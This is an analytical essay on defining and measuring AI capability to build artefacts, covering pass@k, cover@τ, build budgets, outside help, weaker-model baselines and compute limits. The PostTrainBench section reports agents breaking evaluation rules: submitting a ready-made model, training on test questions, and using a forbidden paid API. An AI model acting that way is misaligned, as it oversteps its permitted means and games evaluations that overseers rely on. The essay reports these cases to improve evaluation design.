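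Yue and colleagues found that training mostly doesn't enable a model to solve problems that its base model can't. On 821 olympiad-level maths problems that were not in the training data, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on a single attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained model 63.9%. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American maths competition, another trained version solved 19 at least once in 1,024 attempts. The base model solved the same 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues treated the problems that a model can solve within many attempts as its reasoning boundary, and concluded that training had narrowed it.

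Many maths answers are just numbers, so a model can reach the right one by bad reasoning or a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues took several precautions against this:

- They included programming problems, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works.
- They filtered AIME 2024 by having a model answer without any reasoning and removing the questions that it occasionally got right. On the remaining 18 questions, the curves showed a similar pattern.
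- They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model to 23 of 25.

They add that 128 or 1,024 attempts are affordable, unlike the astronomical number that uniform sampling would need.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) replied in *Beyond Pass@k* that large values of k still reward guessing. One of their examples is a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. The base model reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 attempts. But random guessing among 30 values has a 97% chance of finding the right one within 100 attempts, so a perfect score after 8,192 is no evidence of mathematical ability. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for the same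 reason.

### Counting only what a model solves often enough

Dragoi and colleagues proposed cover@τ, the share of problems that a model has at least probability τ of solving on each attempt. A problem counts towards cover@0.8 only if the model solves it at least 80% of the time.

Suppose one model solves every problem in half of its attempts, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With ten attempts per problem, the erratic model scores 0.999 and the consistent one still scores 0.5. On cover@0.8, the erratic model scores 0 and the consistent one scores 0.5.

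The two measures are closely related. The derivative of 1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ is k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹, so for a single problem with success probability p,

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ dτ

The integral covers exactly the thresholds that this problem meets. Averaging over all problems gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ × cover@τ dτ

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of cover@τ over all thresholds. At k = 1, the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts towards the lowest thresholds. At k = 256, more than 99% of the weight is below τ = 0.02, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds rather than how often.

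Dragoi and colleagues trained versions of a base model on five types of problem from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated maths problems. They then tested these versions out of distribution, meaning on problems that differ systematically from the training examples. GRPO, GSPO and KL-Cov are training methods, and KL-Cov includes a penalty that helps keep the model's answers varied. The table shows averages over the five types.

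| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.34% | 14.94% | 1.10% |
| GRPO | 17.86% | 22.66% | 11.98% |
| GSPO | 18.00% | 20.26% | 15.36% |
| KL-Cov | 28.34% | 33.58% | 23.34% |

The base model solves about 15% of the problems in at least 20% of attempts, but only about 1% in at least 80% of attempts. The KL-Cov version solves about 21 times as many at the 80% threshold. GRPO beats GSPO at the 20% threshold but loses at 80%, so the ranking of two models can depend on the threshold τ as well as on k.

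### Later evidence on the crossover

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning that leads to it are correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on one with many physics questions. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends partly on how well that model detects mistakes, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its judgements by hand.

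This stricter measure is less useful for artefacts. A fuzzer that works is dangerous even if the model's explanation of it is nonsense.

Work from 2026 suggests that the crossover is real but less common than it first seemed. Yang tested nine publicly available trained models for an early lead over the base model followed by a deficit. Only one showed this pattern, and only narrowly, and the result did not survive a correction for the number of tests. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of attempts and its trained version in 12.2%. With 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, Yang confirmed crossovers for two models with 1.5 billion parameters but found no clear loss for two with 7 billion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training and calls the result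 decisive, but a difference that small could be chance.

Each loss Yang confirmed came from 2–3% of the problems, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. The base model had solved each of two AIME questions in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

A model can lose rare successes during training because they may never appear in the training attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) considers a problem that the base model solves in 1% of attempts. If training compares attempts in groups of eight, 92% of the groups contain no success and give almost no signal about that problem. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified version of training, in which a model shifts probability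 between strategies. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. But this condition may not hold, and even when it does, the base model doesn't always overtake the trained one with more attempts.

Training can also extend the boundary of what a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before continuing with reinforcement learning. The models' average pass@256 was then 9.8 percentage points higher than that of the base models. However, the worked solutions came from a teacher, so the models didn't achieve this gain alone.

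Whether a base model or its trained version can solve more problems often depends on how many attempts each is allowed. A capability claim that omits this number could favour either one.

### Two success rates for building

Luck can affect both whether a model builds a working program and whether that program handles a given instance correctly. The build success rate is the probability that one run of the building process, within its limits, yields a working program. The task success rate is the share of new instances that the program gets right. A program counts as working if its task success rate reaches a stated threshold, so a reviewer must set that threshold before anyone can measure the build success rate.

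Combining the two rates into one score is a mistake. Suppose testers ask two models for a program that finds flaws in web servers. In one run out of ten, Model A writes a program that succeeds on 99% of servers, and its other programs are useless. Every program that Model B writes succeeds on 10% of servers. If the testers try one program from each model on one server, each has about a 10% chance of success. But someone who runs each model 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one excellent program from Model A, and will get only poor ones from Model B.

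Build success rates can rise suddenly because building usually takes many steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that if a task has five independent steps, a model that gets each right 30% of the time completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, while one that gets each right 70% of the time completes it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Slightly more than doubling the reliability of each step makes overall success about 70 times as likely. To test this, they trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and gave them problems with two to five operations. Success on whole problems correlated strongly with the product of the success rates for the steps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. A coding agent can notice and repair its mistakes, so its build success rate may be higher than this product.

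The formula for pass@k also assumes that attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends checking this before treating repeated runs as separate trials. Suppose a model misunderstands half of all assignments, fails every run on those, and succeeds in every run on the rest. Its average build success rate is 50%, so the formula gives a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten runs. But ten runs would produce a success on only half of the assignments, the same as one run.

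### Picking the artefact that works

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is right, even if nobody could tell which one. Yue and colleagues chose it because they wanted to measure potential rather than practical usefulness. But someone who wants a working artefact has to find it among the failures.

If a model writes 100 fuzzers and one of them works, an attacker can run them all on a copy of the server and see which one makes it crash. The 99 failures only use some computer time. If the model instead produces 100 designs for a dangerous virus, one of which works, and the user can't tell good designs from bad ones, the user can only pick one at random. The chance of success is 1%, the same as for a single attempt. A definition should therefore give full credit for many attempts only if someone or something can recognise success, which Levin search also required.

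Real checkers make mistakes, and when success is rare, the quality of the checker can matter more than further attempts. Suppose 1% of artefacts work, and a checker accepts all of these but also 5% of the others. Among 10,000 artefacts, it accepts 100 that work and 495 that don't, so only about one accepted artefact in six works. If the checker accepts only 0.1% of the artefacts that don't work, about ten in eleven accepted artefacts work.

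Selection can also make a useless artefact look good. If 1,000 programs answer yes-or-no questions at random, the chance that at least one gets all ten test questions right is 62%. That program still has only a 50% chance of answering the next question correctly. A tester therefore can't measure an artefact's task success rate on the same instances used to choose it.

The description of the test should include the checker. In the *AutoHarness* experiment, for example, the researchers' simulators did the checking. A model that writes its own tests and uses them to choose the right program does more of the task itself.

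### Ruling out coincidence

A high success rate doesn't always show that a model has a capability. A person might sort genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because they have seen those particular vases before, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. Harding and Sharadin use this example to argue that success must not be a coincidence. They propose a conditional analysis, on which a model is capable of a task if it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

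More precisely, a model is capable of a task only if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds across instances of the task when it tries. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" to mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, which doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

They suggest a perturbation test to detect whether a model is trying to do a task. A change to the input that matters for the task should change the output, and a change that doesn't matter should leave it the same. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34, the tester can replace 23 with 24, which should change the answer, and then replace "plus" with "the sum of", which shouldn't. A model instructed to always say 57 fails when the number changes. A model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and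 60 fails when only the wording changes.

To evaluate a model, testers then collect its outputs on many instances under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the perturbation test, and check whether the rest are reliably correct under at least one set. This lets them use the prompt that suits each model best without crediting it for repeating an answer in the prompt. It also keeps refusals from counting as inability. A model that has learned to decline requests for malware doesn't try to write it, so its refusals are no evidence of whether it would succeed if it tried.

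The test needs some adjustment for building, because two good programs for the same task can have completely different text. Testers should compare what the programs do. If they ask for a program that plays 2048 on a larger board, the new program should handle the larger board. If they only reword the request, the new program should play about as well as before. A model that copies a finished program from its prompt will probably fail the larger-board check.

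The test can also rule out the program that prints "yes" when asked whether a remote digit of π is even. Testers can ask the model for programs that answer the question for other digits, including some they know. If the model always writes "print yes", its output doesn't depend on the digit's position, and the one correct answer was a coincidence. This works only if the testers treat the question as one of a family. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that for very specific capabilities, every change to the input may be relevant.

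They also accept that behaviour alone may not show why a model produced an output, and that testers may need to look inside the model. The model may also try on only a few instances. If only five of 100 outputs are correct, it would be rash to call the model reliable, but equally rash to ignore those five when the capability is dangerous.

### Choosing the thresholds

Harding and Sharadin hold that the required reliability depends on the capability. A program that controls a car's brakes needs to work almost every time. An attacker may be satisfied with a fuzzer that finds a flaw in one server out of fifty, if there are fifty servers to try and failed attempts have no consequences.

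The same goes for the build success rate. If a model produces a working attack program in only 1% of runs, an attacker who makes 300 runs and can test the results has a 95% chance of getting at least one. The best chess engine in Acher and Jézéquel's study cost roughly two dollars, and at that price 300 runs would cost 600 dollars. Many people making a few runs each could create the same risk. A 1% rate is more reassuring if every failure alerts the defenders, or if the attacker can't tell which program works.

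Wang and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if the success probability is below about 2.3%, and as feasible if it is at least 12.5%. The lower threshold comes from a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If n attempts all fail, the true success rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 128 attempts, that bound is about 2.3%. At the upper threshold, eight attempts yield one success on average.

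Leaving a gap is sensible, because failing to show that a model can do something doesn't show that it can't. But these numbers are too lenient for severe harms. A model with a 2.3% success rate would succeed at least once in 128 further attempts about 95% of the time. In general, even if a model fails in all of a tester's runs, an attacker who makes the same number of runs could still have a high chance of succeeding at least once.

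A reviewer can instead work backwards from the attacker. If the attacker can make k runs and recognise success, and the acceptable chance of even one success is a, the build success rate must be no higher than

1 − (1 − a)^(1/k)

which is roughly a/k when a is small. For 100 runs and a 5% chance, the limit is about 0.05%. By the rule of three, testers would need nearly 6,000 runs without a success to support that claim. If they can afford only 300, they can support the same 5% figure only for an attacker who makes about five runs.

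## Limit the resources and outside help used in building

Limiting the number of runs achieves little if a single run can last forever, because the model can write and discard any number of programs within that run and still use only one attempt. So the definition needs a building budget, which is the time, compute and data the model may use to produce the artefact. It also needs a limit on outside help, meaning information or work towards the artefact that comes from anyone or anything other than the model.

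### Blind search and endless training

The running budget prevents a weak coder from submitting Levin search as its artefact, because the search takes too long on each instance. But the coder can run the search beforehand and submit the program it finds. Finding a fast 100-bit program this way could take 40 billion years, but the program would then answer each new instance in a fraction of a second. Because the search is systematic, a coder with enough practice instances to weed out programs that pass by luck would have a near-perfect build success rate without knowing anything about the task.

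Training a neural network is a more realistic way to get the same result. The code for a simple training run fits on a page. A coder that knows nothing about chess can train a network on recorded games, and if the network plays badly, the coder can try a larger one or go through every possible setting. This takes very little skill but a lot of compute and examples, which are unlimited without a building budget.

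Training can make even a small network surprisingly capable. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained networks from scratch using only traces, which are records of coding agents at work, with no general training on ordinary text. Chai tested them on 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. A model with 22.8 million parameters (not counting those that represent its vocabulary) solved three tasks, and one with 905 million solved 34. Both models are tiny by current standards.

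A person designed these training runs, so they aren't evidence of what a model could build, but they do show how much skill the data can supply. Chai used no "teacher" (a larger model that guides a smaller one during training), but the traces presumably record the work of much stronger models, so counting only the compute would miss much of what went into the result.

### Copying and hints

A limit on the resources used in building does not prevent copying, because copying uses very few. For example, a model given a finished chess engine in its prompt can return it within seconds. Only a limit on outside help rules this out.

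Few testers would paste in the whole answer, but many give hints, and even a short hint can make a task much easier. Suppose a web server has a million lines of code and one of them contains a flaw. Naming the line takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, bits. By Achille and Soatto's result, 20 relevant bits can make a search about a million times faster. A limit on prompt length wouldn't exclude such a hint, so a reviewer needs to know what the hints were.

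Help can also come from the internet, from software libraries, or from other models. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, ran into all of these when they asked AI agents to train small language models. The agents could search the web and choose their own methods, but they were not allowed to train on the test questions or substitute a different model. Some did so anyway:

- After several failed training runs, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The agent openly described this in its script.
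- MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of a science test, repeating them ten times.
- GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that it could not use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. At around hour seven, with little to show for its efforts, it did just that. By then, the rule had probably dropped out of its context window.

The researchers used a language model to check each run for cheating, and gave flagged runs the untrained model's score. Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the best overall score, had 12 flags in 84 runs. Writing the rules on help into the prompt is not enough, so a reviewer should ask how the testers enforced them.

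### Specify the budget

The table below is a possible specification for the coding model that writes fuzzers.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Time, and how many copies of the model work at once | 24 hours, one copy |
| Compute, including the model's own | One rented computer and $200 worth of tokens |
| Data the model may read or train on | The server's public source code and published reports of old flaws |
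| Tools | A compiler, a debugger and any fuzzer that is free to download |
| Help from people or other models | None after the first instruction |

The number of copies matters because a hundred copies can do up to a hundred days' work in one day. The list of tools includes existing fuzzers because any attacker could download one.

Money is a convenient unit for combining different resources. Rank and colleagues put the cost of renting an H100, an AI chip, at $2.50 to $3 per hour, so each of their ten-hour runs used up to $30 of computing. The agents' own tokens cost from less than $35 to about $910 for a full set of 28 runs. A budget that covered only chip rental would have left out more than half of the most expensive agent's total cost.

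The limits also affect what a model builds. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to teach a small model to write Python functions. It began training on about 203,000 examples, but the training timed out after nearly six hours, with 38% of the work done. Claude then switched to 20,000 examples, fixed an error in the test setup, and finished with another round on 30,000. The small model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%. Claude's first plan might have worked with a 20-hour limit, but if it had only been given six hours, it might have had nothing to submit.

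### Charge the whole chain to one total

If a model builds a second model, which then builds the artefact, the budget has to cover the work of both models. Suppose a coding model uses $5 of tokens to write a training script, which uses $30 of chip time to train a second model. The second model writes 10,000 candidate programs for $400, and testing them costs another $65. The artefact cost $500 to build, but a reviewer who looked at the first step alone would count only $5. The total should also include failed attempts within the run.

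It is less obvious how to treat things that existed before the run. SmolLM3-3B, one of the small models in PostTrainBench, would cost more than $700,000 to reproduce, according to *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026). It would be odd to charge that to an agent that downloaded the model for free. But if the report gives only the $30 the agent spent, readers may think the agent made a capable language model for that amount.

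The simplest way to account for everything is to count whatever the chain uses or makes during the run against the budget, and to list everything that already existed as outside help. The training of the model under test is an exception, because it produced the system the claim is about. Programs the model saved from earlier runs are outside help, unless the testers always load them and treat them as part of the system.

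Researchers who study training compute face the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) leaves distilled models out of its estimates of how efficiently developers use compute. A distilled model's own training run accounts for only part of the compute behind its abilities.

Tracking a long chain requires good records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its computing in GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), along with the type of work, the model and the data, so that outsiders can verify that the company is slowing its research. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. A similar log for a single building run would be much smaller and would show whether the model had handed part of the job to another system.

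### When does drawing out a skill become teaching it?

Before testing a model, evaluators often fine-tune it to draw out abilities that it already has but may not show, for example because it has learned to refuse certain requests. But enough training can teach a network almost anything. Lewandowski and colleagues even found a codebook that turned random networks into universal machines. If evaluators can fine-tune without limit, every large enough network will pass, so the test no longer measures what the original model could do.

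François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, similarly argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system any level of skill by supplying unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. For example, if two models write equally good programs for the game 2048, one after seeing five games and the other after seeing five million games and a strategy guide, the first model contributed more of its program's skill.

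However, skill that depends on extensive data or built-in knowledge still matters to a safety reviewer, because an attack program works just as well if its builder needed five million examples. The reviewer needs to know whether an attacker could obtain the resources to build it. Chollet's argument therefore supports reporting the data and built-in knowledge alongside every score, but it doesn't justify ignoring skills that depend on them.

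In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much a model can be improved after its main training by tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing between several answers, and training on specially generated data. They measured each improvement by how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most of the methods were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The figures are now old, and they came from a review of published results rather than new experiments. They also don't show whether the methods drew out skills the models already had or taught them new ones. A small amount of the right data can teach a new skill, so a low cost doesn't prove that the skill was already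 there.

More recent experiments separate the two more directly. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. Their method works as follows:

1. Take two versions of a small model, one with the ability and one without it. Give both the same questions and record the average difference in their internal activity.
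2. Use a simple linear formula to translate this difference into the internal format of a larger model.
3. Add the result to the larger model's activity at every layer as it answers new questions.

With this method, a base model with 14 billion parameters improved from 61.1% to 71.3% on a set of maths problems, while the version its developer had trained further scored 67.8%. The researchers added the same shift for every question, so it couldn't have contained the answers. Most of the improvement must have come from knowledge the larger model already had. The shift came from another trained model, so the method still used some outside help, but much less than a typical fine-tuning run. The method also worked better for abilities that were already stronger in the model.

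This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing successes more frequent. At the other extreme, Chai's networks started with random numbers, so they had no skill to draw out. Ordinary fine-tuning falls between these cases, and I doubt there is a precise point at which it becomes teaching.

A reviewer can still check whether a better prompt or steering achieves about as much as the training did. If so, the skill was probably latent. The data probably supplied the skill if the same training works just as well on a much weaker network.

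For a safety claim, it also helps to ask whether an attacker could get the training data. If evaluators fine-tune a model on a thousand secret attack programs and it then writes good ones, the result is weak evidence of what an attacker without those programs could do. If the programs are public, the evaluators should count the result, even if the training taught the skill instead of drawing it out.

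### Agents that train models in ten hours

PostTrainBench tests what an agent can build with fixed resources. Each agent receives a small base language model, a test to prepare the model for, internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no starter code, training data or human help. The benchmark pairs four base models with seven tests, for 28 combinations. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page tracks the public results and lists the scaffold for each run, so readers can see which combination of agent model and software produced the score.

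The table shows average scores, in per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March 2026 paper. The "better prompt" includes a few worked examples and leaves out the chat formatting. The official versions are those that the base models' developers trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Untrained, standard prompt | Untrained, better prompt | Trained by the agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
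| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School maths | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent roughly tripled the average score, but a better prompt would have achieved most of this gain without any training. Under the benchmark's weighting, the agent's entire lead over the better prompt comes from function calling (writing correct commands for other software), because its gains and losses on the other six tests roughly cancel out. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail because they give their answers in the wrong format, which is easy to fix. The untrained models scored 8.5% on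 the science test, below the 25% expected from random guessing. So on most tests, the agent probably drew out skills that the small models already had.

The official versions are an unequal human baseline. Their developers used expert teams and thousands of GPU-hours to make models that were good at many things, while each agent had ten hours to prepare a model for a single test. That narrow focus sometimes helped agents beat the official versions. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. To find out whether agents are better than people at this kind of building, someone would have to give human engineers the same ten hours and single goal.

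More time helped only up to a point. Agents reached 10–12% after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for the full ten. In trials with a 20-hour limit, agents often stopped well before the tenth hour. Results also varied a lot between runs. Opus 4.6's score for function calling had a standard deviation of 17.8 percentage points, so a single run would be weak evidence for or against the capability.

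These agents are no longer the strongest available. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers newer ones. In its 153 runs, 18 models tried to improve the method for training a small language model. The score is how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record an agent closes. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap in 8.7 days of work, and Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% in 2.9 days.

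The runs differ in length, which affects the ranking. After 24 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 had closed about 25% of the gap and Claude Opus 4.8 about 16%. But Sonnet 5's best result was 26.8%, after two days, while Opus 4.8 reached 39.4% after three. Sonnet 5 looks like the better builder with a one-day budget, but Opus 4.8 probably is with a three-day budget. A reviewer should ask for results at several building budgets, as with running budgets.

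OpenRSI, an early-stage project, has published sample tasks that allow up to 20,864 H100-hours per run, about 2,000 times as much as PostTrainBench. At the same rental prices, one run would cost more than $50,000. Closing most of the gap on one well-defined problem is also different from doing research in general. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports that early evidence from another test, InnovationEval, suggests the answer is "No".

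### Repeat the build with a weaker model

Even with a clear budget and a full list of help, a good result may owe little to the model. The best way to find out is to repeat the build with the same budget and help, but with a weaker model or none at all. The model's contribution is then

S(M, B, H) − S(M₀, B, H)

where S is the score, M the model under test, M₀ the weaker model or no model, B the building budget and H the permitted help.

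This comparison exposes both failures described above. If the budget is large enough for blind search, M and M₀ both succeed, and the difference is zero. If the prompt contains the finished artefact, M₀ can copy it too, and the difference is again zero. In the web server example, the model added nothing if testers find the flaw just as often by running a free fuzzer for a day without any model.

PostTrainBench includes such a comparison. Using the same scaffold, Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1%, while Qwen3 Max scored 7.4%, which was slightly less than the untrained models scored. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended early without a usable result. So the chip, the tools and the internet were not enough by themselves, and the 9.7-point difference is due to the model using them.

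The agent's measured contribution depends heavily on the baseline, though. If the alternative to Opus 4.5 is a person who writes a better prompt, the baseline is 18.1% and the agent's contribution is slightly negative. The right baseline depends on the claim. The agent may help a user a lot if they don't know how to prompt a base model, but it adds little if they do.

A scaffold can also suit one model better than another. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7% with OpenCode, an open-source one. That 12-point gap is larger than the one between Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 Max. If the weaker model has to use tools that don't suit it, the stronger model's contribution will look too large, so testers should try more than one scaffold with each model.

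When both models succeed, subtracting their scores hides any difference in speed. Testers can instead measure how much more budget the weaker model needs to reach the same result. Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% when allowed up to ten hours, although it usually stopped after two or three. The stronger agents matched that score in one hour.

A contribution of zero may mean that the task is already easy for anyone with the permitted help, which is a reason to worry about the help. It doesn't show that the model is safe, so a reviewer needs to see both scores as well as the difference.

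### Why a compute limit ages

A fixed amount of compute buys more every year, because researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the results of many tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb, developers can reach the same score with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. The estimates were k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297 per year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ after two years to stay equally strict.

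The uncertainty is large, with the yearly factor ranging from 1 to 50 across the three families of models that the researchers used to estimate k. The formula also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which they didn't have enough data to test.

Recent reports suggest that compute is an unreliable guide to capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent progress. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute. The factor depends on the text used for the comparison, and was about 127 for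 maths.

Small models have also become cheaper to build. Chen estimates that about $4,400 of computing is now enough to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from 2024. A $5,000 limit might once have ruled out building such a model from scratch, but it no longer does.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous. A commenter points out that the figures cover most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more compute. Compute limits may therefore still catch the largest training runs, but they are much less suitable for ruling out a dangerous artefact, which may be far smaller than a frontier model.

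One alternative is to limit the result of training instead of the resources it uses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Such a limit doesn't become looser when training gets more efficient. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns during reinforcement learning. Such a limit also can't apply to ordinary programs, such as fuzzers.

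For a claim about what a model can build, it seems better to keep the budget and date it, because the training methods, base models and tools that the model can download will improve even if the model stays the same. If the sixfold yearly gain applied to PostTrainBench, an agent in December 2026 would need only about 2.6 hours to do what took ten hours in March. That gain is an estimate for training large models, so it may not hold for fine-tuning small ones. The only way to find out is to repeat the test with current tools, and a reviewer should ask when the developer last did so.

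## Test whether the limited definition tells models apart

With all the limits in place, the constructive definition reads as follows:

> A model M is capable of a task T if and only if, with the stated outside help and building budget, M produces a working artefact with at least the stated build success rate. An artefact works if it reaches the stated task success rate on new instances of T within its running budget.

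In symbols, let p be the artefact that M builds with help H and building budget B, and let s(p, R) be the share of new instances that p gets right within running budget R. M is capable of T if

P(s(p, R) ≥ s*) ≥ q

where s* is the required task success rate and q is the required build success rate. The probability covers all the chance events in the building process, such as which tokens M happens to sample.

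People often make many attempts and keep the artefact that works. The simplest way to handle this is to treat all the attempts as one building process. The building budget must then cover every attempt, and whatever selects the working artefact counts as outside help.

### A precedent from cryptography

Cryptographers usually rate a security system by the best attack program that runs within a certain amount of computation. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, object that this leaves out the computation needed to find the program. They give strong evidence that there are attacks on widely used systems, such as the cipher AES-128, that would run much faster than the 2¹²⁸ steps people expect. These attacks don't threaten users, because constructing them would take more computation than anyone could manage. In one example, an attack takes 2⁷⁰ steps to run but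 2¹⁴⁰ to find, while a known attack on the same system takes 2⁹¹. Any real attacker would use the known one, but the standard definition rates the system by the attack that runs in 2⁷⁰ steps.

Bernstein and Lange's repair is close to the definition above. They consider a small program B that prints an attack program A, and they limit B's size and the resources used to run each program. They define the system's insecurity as the highest probability of a successful attack that any such B can achieve. The limit on B's size prevents it from containing a copy of A. The probability also covers B's random choices, since otherwise a tiny program that prints random bits would be scored on its luckiest output.

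A capability claim is about one particular builder, whereas Bernstein and Lange consider every possible builder because they are rating the target. Their size limit also doesn't carry over to language models, which are much larger than most of the programs they write and may have memorised some of those programs. For a model, the limits on outside help and the requirement of new instances have to replace the size limit.

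### Relax the limits and the collapse returns

If some program does T, a general coder has some chance of writing it within a finite time, and the program answers each instance after finitely many steps. So if a reviewer raises both budgets and lowers the required build success rate far enough, every general coder counts as capable of T, even with a required task success rate of 100%. The running budget may have to grow with the size of the instance, because one fixed limit might not cover infinitely many instances. If no program does T, no coder counts as capable of it, however far the reviewer relaxes these limits.

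All general coders therefore have the same list of tasks once the limits are gone. They differ in how far someone has to relax the limits before a task appears on the list.

The thought experiment about monkeys and typewriters shows how misleading results for unlimited time can be. Given unlimited time, a monkey that presses keys at random will almost certainly type "Bananas", "I chimp, therefore I am" and the complete works of Shakespeare. Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, calculated the chances when time and the number of typists are limited. One chimpanzee that presses a key every second for about 30 years has a 5% chance of typing "Bananas". A population of 200,000 that types until the end of the universe will almost certainly produce "I chimp, therefore I am", but its chance of producing Shakespeare's works is about 10⁻⁷⁴⁴⁸²⁵⁴.

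### Remove one limit at a time

To see what each limit does, we can remove it and keep all the others.

| Limit removed | Trivial case that returns | What then qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Building budget | Blind search: try every program on practice instances and submit one that works | Any coder that can write the search |
| Running budget | Universal search: submit the search itself | Any coder that can write the search |
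| Outside help | Copying: return a finished program from the prompt | A program that repeats its input |
| Build success rate | A lucky draw: any chance above zero is enough | The uniform sampler |
| Task success rate | Guessing: "print yes" is right about half the time | Any coder that can print a word |
| New instances | A memorised answer table | Any coder that has seen the answers |

The two searches need a checker to recognise success, so removing a budget weakens the definition less for tasks without one. The other four cases don't depend on a checker.

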